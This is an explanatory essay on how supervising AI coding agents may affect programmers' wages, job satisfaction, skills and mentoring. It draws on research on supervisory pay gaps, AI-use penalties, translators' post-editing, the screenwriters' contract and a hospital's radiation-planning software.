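In *The rise in the supervisory wage gap in Western Europe*, Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2026) compared employees in 15 countries who supervise at least one person with employees who supervise nobody. About 28% of the sample were supervisors, so the study mostly covers ordinary team leaders, not executives. After adjusting for differences such as age, education and occupation, supervisors earned about 15% more per hour in 2003. By 2022 the gap had grown by 6.8 percentage points, to roughly 22%. They also cite an older, lower US estimate of 9–10%. For a programmer on €60,000, these estimates imply a supervisor's premium of about €5,000 to €13,000 a year.

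Longer hours don't explain the gap, because the European figures are for hourly pay. Seniority explains less of it because the 15% already allows for age, though not for years with the same employer. Ability is harder to rule out, because companies may promote people who would have earned more anyway. Rabensteiner and Guschanski used UK data that followed the same people over time and found that abler people moving into supervisory jobs explained about a fifth of the *growth* in the gap. They didn't estimate how much of the original gap this explains, so the extra pay for supervision itself could be well below 15%.

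Economists have a reason to expect employers to pay for supervision itself. A careless supervisor can spoil the work of several people, and a boss can't easily tell whether a supervisor is being careful, so it can be worth paying supervisors enough that they don't want to risk losing the job. The same reasoning seems to apply to supervising agents. If the payroll programmer only skims the work of three agents, their mistakes may get through, and the boss can't tell skimming from careful reading until something breaks.

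If responsibility alone explained supervisors' higher pay, their pay should rise with the number of people they supervise, but the evidence for this is weak. In UK workplaces, the pay gap between supervisors and the workers below them grew by about 4 percentage points between 2004 and 2011, even where supervisors didn't take on more people. It seemed to grow faster where they did, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Across Europe, the gap grew more in industries that adopted more digital monitoring, outsourcing and offshoring, which probably weakened the bargaining position of everyone below the supervisors. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a programmer who goes from supervising one agent to five can't count on a pay rise just for the added responsibility.

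Managers also gain from later promotions. In US data for 1997, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published as *Pay premium grows through the ranks* (2000), first-line supervisors earned 13% more than team leaders, and the pay gaps between levels were wider higher up. But people who hope that supervising agents will lead to a management job may find fewer of those jobs available. MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* (2026) puts the average American manager's team at 12 people and attributes this partly to AI. A company with 120 individual contributors needs 20 managers for teams of six, but only 10 for teams of 12.

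### Easy tasks and expert tasks

A worker can also earn more without becoming a manager, if the job comes to need rarer skills. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson, who study automation at MIT, argue that this depends on which tasks a machine takes over. Their two main assumptions are that people who can do a job's hardest tasks can also do its easier ones, but not the other way round, and that tasks come in bundles, so a worker has to be able to do everything that remains in the job.

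If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is more expert. Fewer people qualify for it, and those who do earn more. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, people who couldn't have done the job before can now compete for it, so there are more workers and each earns less. Computers did both of these things to two kinds of clerk in the US between 1980 and 2018:

| Occupation | Tasks computers mostly took over | Number of workers | Hourly pay after inflation |
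|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Simpler ones, such as basic bookkeeping | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | More expert ones, such as spotting items priced below a government minimum | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

The accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% and the inventory clerks' fell by 13%, although computers had automated many routine tasks in both jobs. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They counted a task as more expert if its official description used rare words that belong to a particular field. This measure predicts which occupations pay well.

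Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the falling number of accounting clerks, that computers may simply have let fewer clerks do all the bookkeeping anyone wanted. They also warn, in the introduction to their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), that it is very difficult to know which occupations will do well as AI advances.

The theory could imply either higher or lower pay for the payroll programmer. Moving the monthly reports to a newer library was tedious but not especially hard. If agents mostly take over work like that, the programmer is left with the harder parts, such as knowing the overtime rules and noticing that two tests would pass whatever the tax module did. A beginner would struggle with both. There would be fewer jobs like the programmer's, but they would pay better.

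On the other hand, writing code may have been the part of the job that required expertise. Someone in the payroll department who has never programmed may know the overtime rules better than the programmer does. With an agent to write the code, that person could describe a rule, check some sample payslips and approve the result. The prototypes that MBA students built with agents show that this is plausible. The programmer's expertise would then lose value, as in Thompson's example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value once everyone had GPS.

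Which of these happens depends partly on how much checking employers require. Reviewing an agent's code properly may take more expertise than writing it, because the reviewer has to understand choices someone else made. But Wu and colleagues found that many developers sometimes approve code they don't fully understand. An employer that accepts this doesn't need to pay for someone who can understand the code, so pay may reflect less expertise than the job needs.

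### Why an employer might stop paying for care

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, explain why AI could lead employers to settle for less careful work. In their model, a worker chooses between high and low effort. High effort always produces a good result, while low effort produces one only some of the time, with probability q. The employer sees the result but not the effort, and can't fine the worker for a bad result. To get careful work, it therefore has to pay enough for good results to make the extra effort worthwhile:

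pay for a good result ≥ (cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − q)

Effort takes the worker's time and energy, among other things. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of effort easier, but low effort most of all. An agent can produce passable code in minutes, whereas reading it closely may still take an afternoon. Low effort therefore becomes more tempting, and the employer has to pay more to prevent it.

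Suppose a good result is worth 60 to the employer, and low effort produces one 80% of the time. Before agents, careful work costs the worker 10 in effort and careless work costs 6. Agents reduce these costs to 8 and 2. To get careful work, the employer has to pay at least (10 − 6) / 0.2 = 20 before agents and (8 − 2) / 0.2 = 30 afterwards. If it settles for careless work, it only has to cover the worker's effort and match what the worker could gain elsewhere, which is 5. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions:

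| | Pay for careful work | Employer's profit | Pay for careless work | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 | 40 | 11 | 37 |
| With agents | 30 | 30 | 7 | 41 |

Before agents, the employer does better by paying 20 for careful work, but with agents it does better by paying 7 and accepting that a fifth of the results will be bad. The worker's pay minus effort falls from 10 to 5, even though the work becomes easier.

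In this example, however, once a good result is worth more than 115, the employer keeps the careful job and raises its pay from 20 to 30. The model therefore predicts better pay for people who supervise agents where mistakes are expensive, and worse pay where adequate work is enough. Payroll software is probably closer to the first case, since people notice when their pay is wrong.

Fahn and colleagues don't test this theory on wages. Much of it depends on the assumption that AI helps most with low-effort work. They base that assumption on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, and it may not hold for agents. If agents became very good at helping people *check* code, careful work would get easier faster than careless work, and employers could pay less for it.

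### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Pay rises and promotions also depend on what other people think of someone's work, and using AI can lower their opinion. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) compared how much people pay workers who use AI with how much they pay workers who don't. A later version, *The AI Penalty* (2026), covers 13 studies with 4,956 participants. Participants consistently paid AI users less across different tasks and kinds of pay, including when they paid real gig workers real money. Doubts about the quality of the work didn't account for the difference.

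Participants paid AI users less partly because they thought those users had made less effort. They also thought the AI users had contributed less of the core idea. This resembles the credit half of the credit-blame asymmetry, with money in place of praise. Workers who kept creative control over the core of the task recovered most of the lost pay. So if the payroll programmer works out what causes the rounding error and has the agent write the fix, the pay cut should be smaller than if the agent did both. However, handing over the whole problem saves the most time.

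Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied reputation instead of pay. They ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants and announced their methods and hypotheses in advance. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In one experiment, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues and managers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to admit to using it. In another experiment, which suggests these expectations were realistic, 1,215 people rated employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the others, whatever the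 employee's age, gender or occupation.

The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. When 1,718 people played hiring managers, with their own pay depending on how well their chosen candidate performed, those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as taking notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better suited.

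Programmers also seem to face a penalty for using AI, even though programming is a digital task. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review the same code. When the engineers believed the programmer had used AI, they rated the programmer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, but Reif and colleagues found no such difference, so it is unclear how general this difference is.

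Being judged for using AI doesn't seem to make people more lenient toward others who use it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who had already been judged for using AI scored 20 real profiles of their peers. Each profile showed the person's accuracy in an earlier job and how much they had relied on AI. The workers earned more if their scores matched their peers' performance in a second job, but they still marked down the heavier AI users. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that some people will give up their own money to reduce the earnings of peers who used a language model.

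Most of these experiments involve strangers who know little about each other. Reif points out that the penalty could be weaker for someone whose colleagues already know them as a hard worker. It may also fade as AI becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to colleagues' AI-assisted performance, argues that using AI reveals less about a person once everyone does it. Programmers may be close to that point. But if running agents stops hurting people's reputations because everyone does it, it won't make anyone stand out either.

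Employers often set salaries by looking at what similar jobs pay elsewhere. *AI in the Workplace* (2026) includes interviews with eight IT workers about how AI would affect their pay. One expected no change because using AI "will become normal". Another thought that a company paying for both an AI and a person would try to save money on the person. Eight interviews can't show what will happen to programmers' pay, but the first answer describes a real obstacle to getting a rise. If every payroll company has its programmers supervise agents, a programmer can't point to a better-paid job elsewhere that doesn't involve supervising them.

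### What happened to translators

Many translators went from translating text themselves to correcting machine translations, which is called post-editing, before programmers made a similar shift. Clients usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation from scratch because they expect it to go faster.

Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, earning $250. A client then offers 6 cents a word for correcting machine-translated text. To earn the same, the translator has to correct about 4,170 words a day, two thirds more than before. If careful correction allows only 3,500, the translator earns $210. Reading less carefully can close the gap, but the translator still answers for every word. Even a translator who corrects 4,170 words a day answers for more text for the same money, which would make their effort-reward ratio worse.

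A translator who edits machine drafts at a discounted rate benefits only if the time saved outweighs the discount. The client sets the discount in advance, often before anyone knows how bad the draft is. Fixing a poor draft can take longer than translating from scratch, and the translator absorbs the extra time.

AI seems to have reduced translators' incomes. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which freelance translators' earnings fell by 30% after the release of ChatGPT. That figure alone doesn't show whether clients paid less for each job or offered fewer jobs. It also doesn't show how much of the loss came from post-editing, since some clients may have stopped hiring translators altogether.

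Autor and Thompson's theory offers one explanation. Most of the expert work in translating a simple product manual was writing fluent sentences in another language. Once a machine does that, more people who know both languages can compete to correct the result. In a contract, one wrong word may change who owes what, and few people are qualified to catch it, so the theory would predict that translators of contracts keep more of their pay.

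Post-editors, like people who supervise agents, check plausible output and are responsible for the errors they miss. But a post-editor has the original text to check against, while the payroll programmer often has to work out what the software should do. The programmer also chooses the tasks, gives the instructions and can send the work back, whereas a post-editor often only receives the machine's draft from a client. Programmers who only review what agents send them are therefore more like post-editors than programmers who also design the system are.

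How people are paid also matters. A client can offer a freelancer a lower rate on the next job. Employers rarely cut a salaried programmer's pay so openly, but they can expect more work for the same salary. If the payroll programmer has to approve two thirds more code without a raise, the pay per line falls by 40%, the same drop as in the translator's case.

### The screenwriters' contract

Hollywood studios could have treated screenwriters the way translation clients treated translators, by generating a script with AI, hiring a writer to fix it, and paying for a rewrite instead of a new screenplay. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, won terms in 2023 that prevent this. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains that AI doesn't count as a writer under the contract, so its text doesn't count as a script that someone has already written. A writer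 given an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite counts as its first writer for both pay and credit.

The contract also gives writers some control over how they work. A company must tell them if any material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make them use it. Some programmers have no such choice because their employers press them to use it.

The current agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps all of these protections. According to the WGA's summary, it also requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the deal, including payment for writers, but the summary doesn't mention any right to a share of the money.

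The new agreement also sets a higher minimum fee for jobs in which a studio contracts a writer to replace all or nearly all of an existing screenplay, which is much more work than an ordinary rewrite. The fee starts at $57,500 for a high-budget film. This term has nothing to do with AI, but a software company could similarly recognise that "reviewing" an agent's change sometimes means redoing most of it, and give the programmer as much time as they would get to write it.

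Kim and colleagues found that people cut AI users' pay less when an employment contract forbids it, which suggests that terms like the WGA's can work. But these terms protect the price of each job, not the number of jobs. Writers have fewer jobs because the industry has contracted, the WGA says in its summary, which doesn't blame AI. The terms are also easier to apply to screenplays than to software. A film has named writers, and its contract already sets different prices for a first draft and a rewrite, whereas the payroll programmer gets one salary for everything.

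## Does work stay satisfying when checking replaces making?

A screenwriter paid a first writer's fee to rewrite an AI-generated script may still enjoy the job less than writing one from scratch, and the payroll programmer could get a large pay rise and still find the days duller. Psychologists have long studied what makes a job satisfying apart from the pay, and one of their best-known models helps explain why people who use the same agents can feel so differently about their work.

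### Five features of a satisfying job

J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published the job characteristics model in 1975. They argued that five features make a job motivating:

- skill variety: how many different abilities the job uses
- task identity: how far the worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible result
- task significance: how much the work affects other people
- autonomy: how much freedom the worker has to plan the work and decide how to do it
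- feedback: how clearly the worker can see, from the work itself, how well it went

Oldham had worked on an assembly line, where the job had little variety and no whole product to finish. It still felt meaningful because other people depended on it, which is why the model includes task significance. In the model, variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback lets them know what the result was. Hackman and Oldham combined the five into one score:

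motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Workers rate each feature from 1 to 7, so the score can range from 1 to 343. The payroll programmer might give these ratings, which are invented, to three versions of the job:

| Version of the job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code by hand | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 204 |
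| Only checking agents' code | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | about 69 |
| Directing a whole project with agents | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 228 |

In the checking job, the programmer reviews whatever changes arrive, many of them requested by someone else, and rarely hears what happened to them afterwards. Significance goes up, because more people's pay depends on each day's approvals, but everything else goes down. In the directing job, the programmer works out the overtime rules with finance, divides the work among the agents, reviews it and then looks at the first payslips. The agents could be identical in both jobs, and the employer decides which one the programmer has.

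The formula exaggerates the difference, though. Later reviews of the research supported the five features and their link to satisfaction, but found no good evidence for multiplying the ratings. Adding them gives 29 for writing code, 21 for checking and 31 for directing. The order is the same, but moving from writing to checking lowers the programmer's score by 28% instead of 66%.

Adding the scores also reduces the damage one bad feature can do. Suppose a job scores 7 on everything except autonomy, where it scores 1. Multiplying gives it 49, well below the checking job, while adding gives it 29, the same as writing code by hand. This research therefore gives less support than the original formula does to the view that losing control is enough to ruin an otherwise good job.

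In the model, feeling responsible is also a good thing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found work more satisfying when they worked directly with the AI, took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the outcome. So being accountable for an agent's work doesn't have to make a job worse if the worker also has a real say in that work.

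### Approving a story and planning one

A randomised experiment has compared something close to the checking and directing jobs. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT on a second day. For the second story, they randomly gave each student one of three roles:

- Approving. ChatGPT produced the idea, outline, draft and edits. The student could accept or reject them but wasn't allowed to add ideas.
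- Planning. The student produced the idea and outline, ChatGPT drafted and edited the story, and the student approved the result.
- Sharing. The student and ChatGPT worked together at every stage.

All three roles took about the same time. The students who only approved were less satisfied with the process than the others and found it less flexible. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". The quality of their stories also fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale relative to the sharing group's, after allowing for how well each student had written without AI.

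Like the approvers, the planners left the drafting to ChatGPT, yet they expressed about as much pride in their stories as the students who shared every stage. Deciding what the story would be seems to have mattered more to them than writing the sentences. This supports the optimists' claim that craft can move from making things to deciding what to make, at least for people who really get to decide.

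The result for satisfaction is less certain than the one for quality. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared each student's ratings with that student's own ratings from the first day, the remaining differences between roles could have been due to chance. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, which is very weak by current standards, so some may simply have disliked approving dull stories. The researchers expect the gap in satisfaction to persist as models improve, because people like to use their own judgement however good the AI is. They also think that an approving role may suit routine work that nobody enjoys. The payroll programmer might be happy just to approve the move to a newer library, but not a redesign of the overtime system.

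### What Anthropic's engineers miss

Unlike students writing for course credit, the engineers and researchers in Anthropic (2025) have careers at stake. The company surveyed 132 of its own staff in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They were working with Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which much more capable models have since replaced. The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that makes the tool, so they had reasons to sound positive. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of feelings than of how common each one is.

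The engineers disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One had programmed for 25 years and called feeling competent at it "a core part of my professional satisfaction". Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling" and preferred to put on music and build things by hand. A third missed getting absorbed in reorganising code, but would gladly give that up to get much more done. A fourth had expected to be scared or bored by now but was excited instead, and had realised that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code".

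The job characteristics model explains only part of this disagreement. Hackman and Oldham expected the five features to matter most to people who want to learn and develop at work, and later studies gave that idea mixed support. But none of the features covers whether the activity itself is pleasant. An engineer could direct a varied, important project with plenty of freedom, score 228, and still miss the afternoons with the music on. MacIntyre would call that pleasure an internal good, and a higher score on the five features doesn't replace it.

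Some of what the engineers handed over was no loss. On average, they estimated that 44% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. They also estimated that 27% of it, such as extra experiments and small tools, wouldn't otherwise have been done, so it didn't replace any work they enjoyed. The two shares probably overlap, so they can't be added together. But the 44% estimate implies that the engineers would have enjoyed, or at least not minded, the other 56%, so Claude was doing a good deal more than the drudgery.

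Still, these engineers had a lot of choice. One engineer was less likely to use Claude for more exciting tasks. Most kept high-level design for themselves, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. But between February and August 2025, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of the tasks in Anthropic's records of its coding agent. Anthropic's staff may have become happier to delegate design as the models improved, but someone who stayed in the job for the design work would have reason to watch whether that share keeps growing.

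Getting more done doesn't always feel like an achievement either. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of a system that users never see built a complicated user interface with Claude. When the surprised designers asked whether the engineer had really done it, the engineer said no, Claude had, and "I just prompted it". The optimists would say the engineer had gained a new ability, but the engineer, though pleased with the result, took little credit for it.

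### Could AI take the enjoyable tasks?

Critics worry that agents will take the best parts of a job and leave people to check the results. The study by Ranjit and colleagues offers some support for this worry, since the tasks most open to AI scored higher for happiness and freedom. It compared 3,179 computer tasks that it called "exposed" to AI, meaning they were in the top quarter of a patent-based index, with 2,349 less exposed ones. Exposed tasks included an art director sketching a basic layout and an actuary building probability tables for natural disasters. The less exposed tasks depended more on noticing people's emotions, meeting in person and building relationships.

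The differences may be small for any one worker. Ranjit and colleagues counted a gap as meaningful if it was at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, although they found larger gaps in some industries. More importantly, exposure to AI doesn't necessarily make work less satisfying. An art director might have AI try forty layouts and enjoy choosing among them, or might never use it for layouts at all.

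Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, looked at which tasks workers would like to hand over. They took five questions from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which are jobs that even the people doing them consider pointless. Workers rated how far they agreed, for example, that "the task feels pointless" or that they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances. The researchers combined the answers into one score for each of 620 ratings. High-scoring tasks included processing loan applications, and low-scoring tasks included planning fundraising events. Scores also differed within a single job. One nurse found interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

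The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do all of it. A rise of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score, roughly the step from an average task to one more pointless than five in six others, went with a 0.39-point rise in wanting AI to take over, on a five-point scale. Workers also thought these tasks would need less of their own involvement, by about 0.22 points. Workers would then have two reasons to delegate these tasks, since they are dull and seem to need less supervision. But the workers were guessing how much supervision AI would need, and mistakes in a loan application can do a lot of harm even if the work feels like pure bureaucracy.

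The two papers seem to use the same sample of 202 workers and 171 tasks, so they aren't independent evidence. Their findings are compatible, since AI may be able to take over many tasks that people like even if people would rather give it the ones they find pointless. The outcome then depends on who chooses which tasks to hand over. The payroll programmer might give an agent the library migration and keep the hunt for the rounding error, which is more interesting. A boss who counts finished changes would want agents to do both. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually make this choice, often under pressure to be efficient. They think the central risk is that people will lose a sense of meaning and ownership in their work, rather than lose their jobs.

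### Motivation after working with AI

Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports on four experiments that directly measured a loss of motivation, though not quite the loss critics describe. Yukun Liu, Suqing Wu and three colleagues published the experiments in *Scientific Reports*. About 3,500 participants did two work tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did the second alone, while others did both alone. People who switched from ChatGPT to working alone reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) and a 20% rise in boredom.

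The researchers think people felt less connected to their work when they weren't fully in charge of what they produced. A simpler explanation is that writing an email without AI feels slow just after watching ChatGPT write something in seconds. Either way, the drop came in the task after the one with AI, so it doesn't show that people disliked working with AI, and it may even reflect how pleasant that was. Both tasks were short, so the experiments can't show whether the boredom would fade after a week or get worse over a year.

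The finding matters for people who supervise agents and still do some of the work themselves. If the payroll programmer spends the morning directing three agents and the afternoon fixing a bug by hand, the afternoon may feel duller than it used to. Liu and colleagues suggest that employers rotate people between tasks with AI and tasks without it. That is an odd remedy, because they found that motivation dropped when people switched from working with AI to working without it. Rotation may have other benefits, such as maintaining skills, but people might not enjoy it.

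They also suggest that AI could outline a performance review, which the manager then rewrites in a more personal way. The story-writing experiment gives some reason to try the reverse, with the manager deciding what the review should say and AI helping with the wording. Nobody has compared the two approaches for performance reviews. But a manager who starts from an AI's outline has already handed over the choice of what matters about the employee, which is probably the part that most needs the manager.

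### What surveys of workers add

Surveys can cover real jobs over longer periods, but it is hard to separate AI's effect from other influences in their results. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* reports a moderate link between working with AI and job engagement, which it attributes partly to more meaningful work and more confidence in one's creativity. People who already like their jobs may be more eager to try AI, which would produce the same link.

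The late-2026 surveys of programmers by Wu and colleagues and by Stack Overflow can support either side, because both found that most people liked using AI but also found plenty of dissatisfaction with work. Researchers could learn more by asking the same programmers about variety, wholeness, significance, autonomy and feedback before and after they start using agents, and by recording whether they direct projects or mainly check changes. Without that distinction, average satisfaction could stay flat even if one group became much happier and the other much less happy.

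One widely cited figure should not count as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student in economics, reported that 82% of scientists at a large materials company became less satisfied with their work after AI took over much of the job of coming up with ideas. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal, but articles from before then still repeat the figure. It seemed to give critics a measured fall in satisfaction among skilled people whose work had shifted from creating to judging. Without it, they have to rely on short experiments, interviews and surveys, which are much weaker evidence of a general decline.

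### The paradox of supervision

Even people who enjoy supervising agents today may find it harder to supervise them well in a few years. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude too much.

The engineers described how that could happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code unrelated to the bug, and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude can take them straight to the problem, so they fix it sooner but learn less about the rest of the system. The payroll programmer might have noticed that holiday pay uses the same calculation if they had found the rounding error by hand. Having approved an agent's fix instead, they might not find out until holiday pay goes wrong too.

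A reviewer needs that kind of knowledge. A security engineer said that Claude had offered a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had gained by writing software the hard way. Bainbridge's irony was about factory operators who got too little practice at stepping in when the automatic system failed. A programmer who no longer knows the code well may also fail to notice that there is any reason to step in.

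Some of the engineers weren't worried. One said their skills were certainly fading but could come back if needed. Another thought that talk of getting rusty assumes programming will one day go back to how it was, which they didn't expect. That is a good answer to the fear of losing the ability to write code without help, but not to the worry about checking, because as long as a person has to approve the code, they need to be able to judge it. If agents became so reliable that nobody had to check their work, the paradox would disappear, along with much of the job of supervising them.

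Others said that they were learning faster because they could try out more ideas. Reading code is also practice, and the payroll programmer now reads far more of it than they used to write. So it isn't certain that checking erodes the skills it depends on. Sennett's view that making and thinking improve each other suggests that reading alone won't be enough, but that is a general claim about craft and isn't based on measurements of programmers. As a precaution, some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally did a task by hand even when they knew that Claude could do it.

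### A year with AI in cancer treatment

The longest close study of these worries comes from medicine. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The software, called RadPlan in the paper, proposes how to aim the radiation at the tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and staff review and adjust the plan. RadPlan assists with one kind of task and is not an agent, so the staff's work was closer to the payroll programmer's narrow checking job than to directing a project. Mistakes in radiation treatment, where one doctor said "there are no undo buttons", are also harder to correct than mistakes in most software.

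The study involved 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who work out the treatment plans. The researchers interviewed staff, ran five workshops, and held 52 sessions in which people explained their thinking as they worked. The software was a success by the hospital's usual measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better.

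After a few months, some of the staff noticed changes in themselves. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four possible plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, because the software's plan looked good enough. A senior oncologist said "my intuition is rusting", and explained that bad plans set off an inner alarm less often than before. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software, they managed it but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable.

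Early on, some staff called RadPlan a teammate or an assistant. Later, they talked about becoming "AI babysitters", "button-pushers" or "bystanders in their own practice". They mainly feared losing the interesting part of their jobs, rather than the jobs themselves. One said they wanted to remain a true expert and not just be there to sign off, because otherwise there would have been little point in all their training.

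This is good evidence that people outside software share the worry of Anthropic's engineers, and that the worry can grow while every official measure improves. It is weaker evidence that the staff's skills declined. The study had no comparison group without the software, most of the evidence of decline was self-reported, and only a couple of people took the test without AI. The researchers were also working with the staff on ways to prevent skill loss, which may have made everyone quicker to notice signs of it.

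A few of the staff found ways to keep up their skills without waiting for the hospital to act. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another turned checking into a game: the team predicted RadPlan's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. The payroll programmer could do something similar by guessing the cause of the rounding error before reading the agent's explanation. This would take a few minutes and bring back a little of the puzzle-solving that made the job enjoyable.

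## What happens to mentoring, for mentors and juniors

Giving the rounding error to an agent can also remove a conversation between two people. Suppose a graduate joined the payroll team last month. Before agents, the payroll programmer might have given the graduate that bug, answered a dozen questions about overtime and reviewed a clumsy first attempt. Now an agent fixes it in ten minutes, and the two may not speak all day. The graduate loses a teacher, and the programmer loses some mentoring rewards, which are what a person gains from helping a less experienced colleague develop, such as satisfaction, respect and lasting ties. One loss can occur without the other, since the graduate might learn just as much from an agent while the programmer still misses being asked.

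### What mentors gain

*Career benefits associated with mentoring for mentors* (Ghosh and Reio, 2013) combined the results of 18 studies of mentoring at work. People who had mentored someone were slightly more satisfied with their jobs than people who hadn't, with a correlation of 0.12. If half of a company's staff were mentors, that correlation would put about 55% of the mentors in the more satisfied half of the staff, compared with 45% of everyone else. Mentors were also slightly more committed to their employers, but there was no clear difference in how many planned to leave.

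The largest correlation (0.44) was between giving career help, such as coaching someone or recommending them for promotion, and the mentor's own career success. But it comes from only two studies with 287 people in total, and the mentors rated their own success.

Even these figures may overstate what mentoring does for mentors. Ghosh and Reio say they can't rule out that the mentors were already more satisfied and successful before they began. Contented people may have more patience with other people's problems, and people whose careers are going well have more introductions and recommendations to offer. Ghosh and Reio recommend measuring people's satisfaction before they start mentoring and following them afterwards.

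A programmer who stops mentoring should therefore expect little loss of job satisfaction on average, if any. Some people would lose much more. Ghosh and Reio describe an influential 1985 study by Kram in which mentors spoke of the satisfaction of helping someone develop, and for mentors like these, that may be the best part of the job. Most of this research concerns relationships that last months or years. A programmer loses much less than that when an agent answers one question about a file name.

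### What juniors get besides answers

Agents can now answer most technical questions, but mentors do more for juniors than answer questions. They put juniors forward for projects and promotions, which researchers call sponsorship. They also introduce juniors to the right people, keep them out of office controversies, and show them respect even when they fail. If an agent told the head of payroll that the graduate was ready for something bigger, its opinion wouldn't carry as much weight as a mentor's.

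Juniors also pick up tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words or pass on. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) studied ten junior and ten senior software engineers in the summer of 2025. One junior said they still went to people with "why" questions, because an AI can't help "when the reason for a decision is sitting in someone's head". The payroll company, for example, might round overtime after every shift instead of every week because of an argument with a client six years ago. If nobody wrote that down, even a more capable agent wouldn't have access to it.

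In Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's well-known theory of apprenticeship, newcomers come to belong to a community by doing small, low-risk jobs that need doing, and gradually move on to more important ones. A senior engineer in South Korea remembered doing minor work diligently and looking up tutorials to learn more. Colleagues noticed and began handing over harder tasks. The engineer learned from the small jobs and also earned colleagues' trust by doing them.

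The measured benefits for juniors are modest too. *Career benefits associated with mentoring for protégés* (Allen, Eby and colleagues, 2004) found that the research generally supported the benefits of having a mentor, but the effects on objective outcomes such as pay were small.

### Asking the agent first

The best-documented change is that people now ask an AI before they ask a colleague. When Anthropic interviewed its own engineers and researchers in 2025, one estimated that 80–90% of their questions went to Claude. Some were relieved not to take up a colleague's time. Another disliked how often people replied "have you asked Claude?"

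One senior engineer found it sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". However, about half of the people interviewed said collaboration in their teams hadn't changed.

Smaller studies elsewhere describe the same habit. Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies and concluded that consulting AI instead of colleagues was weakening mentoring and learning from peers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, one junior's mentor suggested, at the end of their time together, taking any further questions to ChatGPT. But another junior said that senior engineers were usually too busy to review code thoroughly, so for juniors in that position, AI may not be replacing a mentor.

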